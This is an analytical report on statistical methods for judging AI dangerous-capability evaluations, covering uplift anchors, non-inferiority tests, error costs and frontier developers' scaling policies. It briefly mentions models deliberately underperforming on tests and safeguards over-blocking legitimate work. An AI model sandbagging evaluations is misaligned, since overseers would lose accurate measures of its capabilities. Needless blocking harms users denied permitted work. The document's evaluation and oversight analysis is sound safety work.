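Many developers compare a model's score with that of human professionals. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, treats precisely specified human baselines as critical for judging what a new model adds. These baselines give a score some meaning, but they are poor anchors for uplift. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account of the laboratory trial published by METR (2026). Yet Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices on the core laboratory tasks. A professional's score also comes from the same test as the model's, much like the questionnaire items that some medical researchers wrongly used as anchors.

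Real attacks would be the most meaningful anchor. Anterola and colleagues think this is feasible for cyberattacks, because incident reports and simulated networks let researchers correct a wrong estimate. It isn't feasible for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that researchers have nothing to check a forecast against.

Even for cyberattacks, the anchor is imprecise. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A model that caused an extra $5 billion of damage would add 1% to the $500 billion estimate, an increase nobody could detect. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the evidence arrives only after the model is released.

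The FDA's criteria for a credible anchor show where each candidate falls short:

| Anchor | Measures the same thing as the test? | Evidence for how much change matters | Timing | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with people | Partly, since people do safer stand-in tasks | Rough bounds, such as 2.8 times | Often months later | Unknown for dangerous tasks |
| Blind expert grading of transcripts | Yes, for written advice | No agreed standard | Days or weeks later | Unknown |
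| Professionals' scores | Yes, but on the test itself | None for uplift | Available at once | Not an outside measure |
| Observed attacks | Partly, since harm also depends on attackers and defences | Strongest, in money or lives | After release | Not yet measurable for single models |

Trials remain the best anchor for biological risks, despite their cost. Blind grading could cover more models between trials if researchers first check it against a trial. For cyberattacks, a simulated network is a reasonable substitute for real incidents.

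### Objections to using the link

Critics could object that the models in such an analysis are few and closely related. Successive versions from one developer share much of their training, so eight models may provide little more information than three or four unrelated ones. Model scores also rise over time, and so does people's skill at using AI. If researchers test each model in a different year, score and uplift could be correlated even if better models gave no more help.

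Merali's experiments suggest a remedy, testing many models in one trial. Researchers could randomly assign each of several hundred people either to one of eight or more models, including old and weak ones, or to a group without AI. Everyone would do the same tasks in the same month. The uplift estimate for each model would be imprecise, but the analyst would need only the overall relation between test score and uplift. Including models from several developers would help address the problem of shared training.

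A second problem is that new models often score higher than any model in the data. In the invented example, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 78%, above the highest observed score of 63%, and the 95% interval has no upper limit within the test's scale. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a dangerous capability need not appear after the milder ones meant to warn of it, and that both could arrive together. A line fitted to weaker models would then give no warning. The developer can limit this risk by treating any score above the observed range as a reason for a new trial, whatever the line predicts.

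Anchors also become outdated as freely available tools improve. Suppose 5% of people complete a task unaided and 15% complete it with a certain model, for an uplift of 3. If free tools later raise the unaided rate to 10%, the uplift falls to 1.5, although the model is as capable as before. OpenAI avoids a moving baseline by defining its "High" biological threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, but researchers can't easily restrict participants to those tools. They could instead include the same old model in every new trial. If its uplift had halved since the last trial, they would know that the conditions had changed and could adjust the line.

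The hardest objection to answer is that results on safe tasks may not predict results on dangerous ones. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers have no agreed tests for preparing a weapon or delivering it. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count only uplift at the stages that now stop attackers. Nobody has published adequate estimates for those stages.

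The uplift ratio can hide this problem. A model that doubles the chance of success at the planning stage gives an uplift of 2 for the whole attack, even if the overall chance of success rises only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Help with one of the harder stages could raise the overall chance far more.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another, similar one before relying on a safe task to predict uplift on a dangerous one. In their main text, they give an R² above 0.25 as an example of strong enough prediction, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5, but they recommend a minimum correlation of only 0.25 in their appendix. Even the stricter standard is lenient, because at an R² of 0.25 the typical error in predicting uplift is still 87% as large as if researchers ignored the safe task and always guessed the average.

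## Showing that a meaningful increase has not happened

When a developer releases a model it considers safe, it often claims that the model's dangerous capabilities have not risen by an important amount. It usually supports this claim with a test that found no significant difference. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published uplift trials, six of the nine entries report only non-significant results, and four of those six give no uplift figure.

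A non-significant result is weak evidence that no meaningful increase has happened. Suppose experts have decided that a 10-point rise on the virology test would matter, and the new model has in fact improved by 10 points. If each model answers a separate set of 50 questions, the comparison will fail to reach statistical significance 83% of the time. With 200 questions each, the figure is 48%.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the developer fixes a margin, the largest increase that it may treat as unimportant. It can then claim that nothing important has changed only if the data exclude an increase larger than the margin. When the data are poor, the developer must report that it could not exclude an important increase. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, distinguishes detecting a change from certifying that no important change has occurred.

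### Two one-sided tests

Statisticians usually test for equivalence with two one-sided tests, a procedure that Schuirmann described in 1987. Let *d* be the observed change in score, SE its standard error and *m* the margin. The tester tries to reject two hypotheses:

1. The true score has risen by *m* or more. The tester rejects this if (*m* − *d*)/SE is greater than 1.645.
2. The true score has fallen by *m* or more. The tester rejects this if (*d* + *m*)/SE is greater than 1.645.

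5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. If the tester rejects both hypotheses, the two models count as equivalent within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes that rejecting both hypotheses is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −*m* and +*m*.

Running two tests does not double the 5% error rate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves this from the fact that two events can't both happen more often than either happens alone. If the true rise is at least *m*, the first test wrongly succeeds at most 5% of the time, so both tests succeed at most 5% of the time.

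A claim about dangerous capability needs only the first test, which makes it a non-inferiority test. In a drug trial, such a test checks that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. Here "worse" means more capable, and the developer can exclude an important rise if

*d* + 1.645 × SE < *m*.

The second test is still worth running, because a large fall in a newer model's score suggests weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance.

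Suppose the margin is 10 points and the observed rise is 4. If the two models answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error is 5 points and the upper bound is 4 + 8.2, or 12.2, so the developer can't exclude a 10-point rise. If both models answered the same 200 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error is 3.5 and the upper bound is 9.8, so the developer can exclude it. The observed rise isn't statistically significant in either case (p = 0.42 and 0.25), so reporting only significance would hide this difference.

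| Observed rise | Standard error | Statistically significant? | Upper bound | 10-point rise excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | No | 12.2 | No |
| 4 | 3.5 | No | 9.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | Yes | 6.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 3.5 | Yes | 14.8 | No |

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean and found a statistically significant gap between the languages for four of them. The largest gap was 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

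The upper bound accounts only for chance variation. If weak elicitation lowered the new model's score by three points, the best estimate of the rise is 7 points instead of 4, and the upper bound becomes 12.8 even with the smaller standard error.

In a non-inferiority test, the 5% error rate is the chance of clearing a model whose true rise equals the margin, which is a miss. Power is the chance of clearing a harmless model, so low power causes false alarms. Singh gives a formula for the number of shared questions needed to clear an unchanged model 80% of the time:

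*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*p*/*m*)²,

where *p* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On the virology test *p* is about 0.25, so a 10-point margin needs about 155 questions and a 5-point margin about 620. If the model has truly risen by 4 points, the 10-point margin needs about 430, because only 6 points separate the truth from the margin.

Singh applies the formula to two-sided equivalence, where it underestimates the number of questions needed. With that number, each of the two one-sided tests succeeds 80% of the time, but both succeed together only 60% of the time. Raising the joint success rate to 80% takes nearly 40% more questions. The formula is correct for the one-sided claim that capability has not risen.

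### Choosing the margin

The margin should be no larger than the change threshold, since the developer wants to exclude any change that would alter its decision. The developer must also set the margin before seeing the results, because after seeing an upper bound of 9.8 it could find reasons to choose a margin of 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure register of study plans, which would let a developer commit to a margin without publishing details useful to attackers.

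AI researchers rarely set a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one altered to use less memory, performed as well as the original, and found no numerical margin stated beforehand for any of them.

Researchers who do set a margin tend to base it on convention or on the scores themselves. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale and defended it as stricter than half a standard deviation (0.44 points). The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so a margin of 0.2 would have reversed the conclusion. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), an internal protocol set the margin at 10 percentage points, but the archived materials contain no rationale based on costs or statistical power. Such margins may be adequate for comparing software, but a margin for a dangerous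 capability needs to be anchored to something outside the test, for the same reasons a change threshold does.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) illustrates the temptation to adjust a margin. With a preset margin of 5 points, one system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. It was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only with a margin of 7 points, and the researchers reported "near-parity" instead of widening the margin.

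A developer with no defensible margin can still report the smallest rise that its data exclude. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes this approach, so its conclusion doesn't depend on a chosen margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and warns against treating them as proof of equivalence. If the bound is larger than any defensible margin, the result is inconclusive. In the example with the larger standard error, the developer would report that it had excluded rises of 12.2 points or more, and a reader worried about a 10-point rise would know that the test had not ruled it out.

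### How the costs of the two errors set the rule

The 5% error rate is a convention, and a developer can replace it with a rule based on costs. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the true rise exceeds the margin, *F* for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a miss. Failing to respond has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The developer should respond when

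*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. This is the earlier rule, *p* > *C*/*L*, with *C* already subtracted from the loss caused by a miss.

Estimating *p* requires a prior, which describes what the developer believed before the test. A flat prior treats every size of change as equally likely. Under that prior, the probability that the true rise exceeds 10 points is 11.5% with a standard error of 5, and 4.3% with a standard error of 3.5. The developer should respond in the first case but not in the second. The non-inferiority test gives the same results because, under a flat prior, the conventional 5% test is identical to the cost rule with a ratio of 19. A developer who adopts the convention is therefore treating a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary response, perhaps without noticing.

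Other ratios give very different rules:

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Respond if the probability is above | Respond if the observed change is above (SE 3.5) | Respond if the observed change is above (SE 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +10.0 points | +10.0 points |
| 4 | 20% | +7.1 | +5.8 |
| 19 | 5% | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| 99 | 1% | +1.9 | −1.6 |
| 999 | 0.1% | −0.8 | −5.5 |

With a ratio of 999 and the larger standard error, the developer would have to respond even if the new model scored five points lower than the old one. The test result would then have almost no effect on the decision. At that ratio, the developer should either use a much more precise test or respond to every model.

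### The prior and the price of catastrophe

A flat prior is rarely realistic, because developers know something about a model before they test it. They know, for example, that a minor update usually changes scores less than a new generation trained with far more computing power. The table gives the probability, under three priors, that the true rise exceeds 10 points when the observed rise is 4. The last two priors are invented bell curves.

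| Belief before the test | SE 5 | SE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| Minor update: average rise 2 points, SD 4 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| New generation: average rise 12 points, SD 6 | 24% | 9% |

With a cost ratio of 19, the developer would clear the minor update on either test but would not clear the new generation on either. Past releases can inform the prior, but a developer eager to release a model could easily persuade itself that the update is minor, so it should publish the result under a sceptical prior as well as its own. If both priors lead to the same decision, there is no need to settle which is right.

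The prior matters just as much when harmful results are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same rule for weighing errors to calculate how many prompts a model must answer without harm to justify believing that its harm rate is 0.5% and not 1%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a tester who starts with even odds needs 915 prompts, and one who starts at ten to one in favour of the lower rate needs 458. If the two rates are a hundred times smaller, the numbers are about 92,000 and 46,000, so even with a favourable prior the test is too large for most developers to run.

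The cost of a miss is harder to estimate than the prior. Suppose a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, a false alarm would delay a release at a cost of $5 million, and missing an important rise would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. The expected cost of a miss is then $100 million, 20 times the cost of the delay, so the developer should respond when *p* is above 4.8%. That cutoff falls to 0.5% if the added chance is 1 in 100 and rises to 33% if it is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of ten, and the damage is also uncertain.

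A developer that releases any model without proof of safety has accepted some ratio, even though some people would object to mass death being weighed against other losses at all. Leaving the ratio unstated only makes it harder to criticise. If the loss were treated as infinite, *F*/(*F* + *M*) would be zero and no finite test could clear any model. The most practical course is for a regulator, or failing that the developer, to choose a ratio in public and show how the decision would change if it were ten times higher or lower.

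### Many tests and repeated looks

A developer that runs many tests on each model can guard against mistaking chance rises for real ones with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a rise has to exceed 3.02 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be statistically significant.

The correction prevents false alarms but makes it easier to miss real increases. If the true rise on one test is 10 points and the standard error is 3.5, the chance of missing it is 18% without the correction and 57% with it. A developer could also make a worrying result lose statistical significance by adding irrelevant tests to the set. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want lenient corrections for uplift studies, and ask researchers to report results with and without them, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. They also recommend 95% power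 and equivalence tests. Together, these recommendations are sound for a warning system, as long as readers expect an occasional rise to be due to chance.

Non-inferiority tests, by contrast, need no correction to keep the chance of a miss at 5%, provided the developer claims that no capability has risen by an important amount only when every test excludes such a rise. The reasoning is the same as for the two one-sided tests. Requiring every test to pass causes more false alarms, however. With a margin of 10 and a standard error of 3.5, an unchanged model passes one test 89% of the time, but passes ten independent tests only about 30% of the time. Longer tests are the best way to reduce these false alarms.

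Retesting only after failures makes a developer more likely to clear a model wrongly. A model whose true rise equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Checking results as they arrive has a similar effect. If the developer looks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the bound falls below the margin, the chance of wrongly clearing that model rises from 5% to about 13%. The developer can avoid this problem by planning the early looks in advance and using a stricter bound at each. If it retests after a failure, it should pool the new data with the old.

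A developer that keeps testing until it finds an alarming rise will raise too many false alarms. If it instead keeps testing until it gets a reassuring result, it will miss dangerous models.

### The cost of too much caution

Developers have reason not to respond to every measured rise in capability, because a false alarm can delay a model that would have helped doctors, programmers or the people who defend computer systems. It can also lead to safeguards that block legitimate work.

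Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. As the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. In the September 2026 system card for both models, Anthropic accepted that its filters would keep blocking some harmless uses, since the model's greater cyber capability called for a wider safety margin. For biology, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This loss of usefulness would be worth accepting if the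 danger were real, but when the alarm is false, users get less useful models with no gain in safety.

Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to act on a true one. Suppose one model in 50 has an important rise, and a cautious rule catches 95% of those but also flags 20% of the others. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Staff who have investigated ten false alarms may investigate the next alarm less carefully, which would raise the miss rate above the planned 5%.

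The cost rule already limits caution, provided the developer counts these costs in *F*.

### What recent system cards have ruled out

Anthropic's system cards often claim that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. They refer to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

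| Model and date | Claim | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards | Uplift of 2.8 times |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Does not cross CB-2, but "much less clear" than for earlier models | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Does not cross the threshold for automated AI research | None in the card's summary |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Does not cross that threshold, with research capabilities "comparable" to Mythos 5 | None in the card's summary |
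| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Does not cross CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | None |

The 2025 decision came closest to a non-inferiority test, with Anthropic's bound of 2.8-fold uplift as the margin. On the most favourable reading of the figures for Opus 4, the upper one-sided bound is about 3.4. This exceeds the margin, so the test would have supported adding the safeguards that Anthropic added. In the novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper one-sided bound is about 2.3, which excludes 2.8-fold uplift.

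The 2026 cards rely more on judgement. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model scored 0.77 on a long virology task, below the 0.80 it considers notable and the 0.81 that Claude Mythos Preview scored. Anthropic did not consider the fall meaningful. It explained that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, which is better evidence than assertion alone. In September, Anthropic updated another virology test, and the score for Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while the score for Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic again did not consider the differences meaningful. It may well be right both times, but without a stated margin, readers cannot check whether it would dismiss a rise of 0.04 in a new model as readily as a fall of the same size.

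Both cards do set fixed score levels that mark notable capability on each test, such as the 0.80, but these don't define how large a change matters. Models have also passed many of them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated virology test, where experts average 0.22, so that result can't help rule out danger.

Some tests of AI research can also no longer show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic used to run a set of "rule-out" tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one, and Anthropic stopped relying on the set. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information that Anthropic shared.

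Anthropic argued that Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a reasonable way to clear a weaker model, but the conclusion is only as strong as the case for Mythos 5, which rested mainly on staff finding that the model could not replace them. Anthropic described Opus 5's research capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5. This is an equivalence claim, which cannot be tested without a margin for how much the two models may differ.

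Small studies with people can also miss real differences. In September, Anthropic compared two teams of plant disease specialists with three teams of general biologists, all using Mythos 5.1. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the company concluded that general biologists with the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. But even if both specialist teams had outranked all three others, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. The exercise was therefore too small to find a significant difference in rank, and the lack of one is weak evidence that the gap had closed. Concluding that it had closed errs towards caution here, because it makes the model look more helpful, but it is the same mistake as treating a non-significant rise as proof of safety.

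An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but objects that no independent group checked the claim before release. It also estimates that people attempting one of the biology tasks had two to ten times the model's resources. The model's score may therefore understate its ability, and an upper bound calculated from that score may be too low by an unknown amount.

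A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of real people. More results probably deserve that label. OpenAI made a similar admission when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

A developer that can't rule out a meaningful increase in capability may still be able to justify release, but the justification has to rest on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, says that protections against cyber and biological misuse made Fable's general release possible. To support that claim, Anthropic needs evidence that attackers can't get past the protections, and a capability test can't provide it.

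## What a new model is compared with, and when it must be tested again

A change threshold of ten points means little until the developer has chosen a reference model, the earlier model it compares the new one with. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 5 was safe partly by showing that it scored below Claude Mythos 5. If the company had compared it with a model from 2024, it would almost certainly have found a large rise in scores. A developer could choose its previous model, the last model it assessed in full, a fixed early model, or the best model that other developers have released.

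### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer may skip the full assessment of a new model if the virology test excludes a rise of 10 points or more. The starting model scores 52%, and each of the next five scores 4 points more than the one before. If the standard error of every comparison is 3.5 points, the one-sided upper bounds on the rise are:

| Release | Score | Upper bound, compared with previous model | Upper bound, compared with starting model |
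|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Second | 60% | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Third | 64% | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Fourth | 68% | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| Fifth | 72% | 9.8 | 25.8 |

All five models pass when the developer compares each with its predecessor, even though the fifth scores 20 points higher than the starting model. Only the first passes when the developer compares each with the starting model.

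A more precise test makes this worse. With a standard error of 3.5 points, a model that has truly improved by 4 points passes only about half the time, so at least one of the five models would probably fail by chance. If the developer cut the standard error to 1.5 points, all five would pass at least 95% of the time. Each result would be correct, since no model improved by 10 points over its predecessor.

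In non-inferiority trials, drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. Suppose an established drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If researchers compare each new drug with the last one approved, five drugs in a row could pass with cure rates that each fall by 4 points, and the fifth would cure 50% of patients, the same as the placebo.

The usual remedy is to compare every new drug with the established one and to base the margin on how far the established drug outperformed a placebo. If regulators want a new drug to keep at least half of that 20-point advantage, it must cure at least 60% of patients, no matter how many drugs came in between.

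Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of such trials in 2010 and found that biocreep was rare unless the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. This is not very reassuring for AI developers, because they design each new model to be more capable, whereas nobody designs a new drug to be worse than the old one, so biocreep usually takes a run of bad luck. Developers also often change their marking schemes and elicitation, which corresponds to the changing drug effect under which biocreep appeared in the simulations.

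### Which earlier model to use

Comparing a model with its predecessor takes little effort and is fairly precise, because closely related models tend to get the same questions right. It can show a developer what an update changed, but it is a poor basis for skipping a full assessment.

If the developer uses the last fully assessed model instead, small rises can't add up unnoticed, because a model that skipped the assessment never becomes the reference. In the example, the second release would need a full assessment and, if it passed, would become the new reference at 60%. The third release would then be exempt, and the fourth, at 68%, would need the next assessment. This works only if assessors judge what each model can do in its own right. If they argue only that it is slightly more capable than the last one they assessed, the rises add up again in larger steps.

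A fixed early reference also prevents accumulation, but after a few releases every new model exceeds it by more than the margin. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy updates that when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6. Nearly all later frontier models will exceed Opus 4.5, so the promise amounts to a report on each of them. That commitment is reasonable, but a developer can't use such a rule to decide which models need extra testing.

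Fixed references, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk, are more useful for defining a capability threshold. A footnote to Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons similarly suggests judging what a team could do without the model as if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model would be compared with what people could already do with the previous one, and the threshold would rise as models improved.

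### Comparison with competitors' models

A developer may argue that releasing a model adds little danger if attackers can already get an equally capable one elsewhere. This argument has some merit, but capability gains can also add up across companies. If two companies take turns releasing models, each 4 points better than the other's latest, the best available model gains 20 points in five releases, even though each company can truthfully say that it added only 4 points each time.

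A new model should also be compared with what attackers can actually obtain. If a competitor's safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, its model gives attackers much less help than its raw score suggests. But attackers can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download, so the most capable of these models is usually the fairer comparison.

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI describes. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company no longer commits to following its full safety recommendations regardless of what other developers do. It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

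The current policy restricts how Anthropic may use this reasoning. If the absolute risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if all competitors with such models have made that case and Anthropic can't match their safeguards.

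OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risk has changed and announces the adjustment. Publishing the absolute risk beside the comparison is the more important protection, because it lets readers see when small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

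### Effective compute and the fourfold rule

For about sixteen months from October 2024, Anthropic used a numerical rule to decide when a model needed a full assessment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the rule. A preliminary check established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a full assessment, meaning that its effective compute had risen at least fourfold or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If neither was true, the model needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy ordered a full assessment.

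Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic defined a rise by a factor of *K* as the improvement in performance that the developer would have got by training the baseline model with *K* times as much computing power. To calculate it, a developer first measures how performance improves with computing power under the old methods. If each doubling produces an improvement of *s*, and the new model has improved by *d*, then

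*K* = 2^(*d*/*s*).

Suppose each doubling of computing power lowered the baseline model's prediction error by 0.05, and the new model's error is 0.10 lower. The improvement equals the effect of two doublings, so effective compute has risen fourfold. The developer might have used only twice as much actual computing power and gained the rest from better methods.

Effective compute is therefore a test result expressed in units of computing power, though its name suggests an input to training. Anthropic introduced the fourfold condition as a measure of performance on automated tests in fields relevant to its capability thresholds. Measuring a rise in performance in units of computing power has some advantages over measuring it in percentage points. The scale has no ceiling at 100%, and a developer can estimate before a training run whether the new model will exceed the limit, so the developer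 has time to organise the tests.

However, the conversion magnifies small errors. If the measured improvement in the example were off by 0.02 in either direction, *K* would be 3.0 or 5.3 instead of 4. A fourfold rise also has no known connection to a particular amount of harm. OpenAI's first framework (2023) called for testing at every twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's (2024) aimed for testing at every sixfold rise, so the choice of four looks like a convention.

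Anthropic was right to compare each model with the last one it had fully assessed, because this counted successive small increases together. Three increases of 1.6 times would have multiplied to 4.1, passing the usual fourfold limit and requiring a full assessment. If a full assessment put a model just below a capability threshold, the responsible officer could set a lower limit on further training until stronger safeguards were ready.

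### What the compute measure misses

Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models, before reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It used calendar time for the later improvements because it had no more precise metric for estimating their effect.

Recent work on pretraining loss shows that a measure limited to the first stage of training can miss a lot. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

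Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A rule based on pretraining loss would have treated the two models as equivalent. The scores appear to be on Epoch AI's index, on which five points once corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 22-point difference would mean a horizon about 20 times as long.

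Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all of them (95% interval 35% to 75%). A rule based on pretraining alone would therefore miss about half of the improvement. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading closed models, or if a limit on perplexity led developers to put more effort into other methods.

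Comparing perplexity between companies is also difficult. Developers usually report it per token, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token would be 0.70 and 0.54, so the second would appear much better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still need to test on the same text, and OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own code.

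Calendar time has a different weakness. If progress speeds up, a fixed interval allows more improvement between tests. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A compute rule would catch such an acceleration. But if fine-tuning and elicitation sped up by the same factor of seven, a six-month interval would allow seven times as much improvement as before. To keep the amount constant, the developer would have to shorten the interval to about 26 days.

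### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in December. The company must now publish a new analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy doesn't define "significantly", so Anthropic has to judge whether a model qualifies.

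A separate rule covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow decision delays publication. Anthropic also publishes a general risk report every three to six months, regardless of what its models can do.

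Comparing a new model with all previously analysed models should stop small capability increases from adding up, provided each analysis examines the model's capabilities directly. An analysis in a system card counts, so the reference can change with almost every release. If each new model is cleared in its system card as comparable to its predecessor, the policy does not stop small increases from accumulating.

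Anthropic's reasons for avoiding fixed tests date from its 2024 revision. It found that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they represented. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons not to fix the questions years ahead, but they don't explain why Anthropic can't state, before testing a particular model, how large an improvement it would consider significant.

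### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI has also moved from a numerical rule towards judgement. Its 2025 framework, which replaced the twofold rule, covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capabilities, and OpenAI decides what counts as significant.

OpenAI's capability thresholds are descriptions too. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, concludes that Astra met the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold. It says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. OpenAI again has to judge how many systems is enough and how well protected they must be. Here it made the more cautious judgement, after gathering more evidence than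 it had in August.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework combined its sixfold rule with testing after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests. Each test has an "alert threshold", set low enough that a model should reach it before reaching a critical capability level (the company's term for a capability threshold). The gap between the two has to leave room for the model to improve before the next round of tests.

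Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 80% on the virology test, scores rise by at most 12 points between rounds of testing, and measurement error could hide another 6 points. The alert threshold should then be 80 − 12 − 6, or 62%. If scores rose twice as fast and the developer didn't test more often, the alert threshold would have to fall to 50%. Developers should therefore set the time between tests and the change threshold together.

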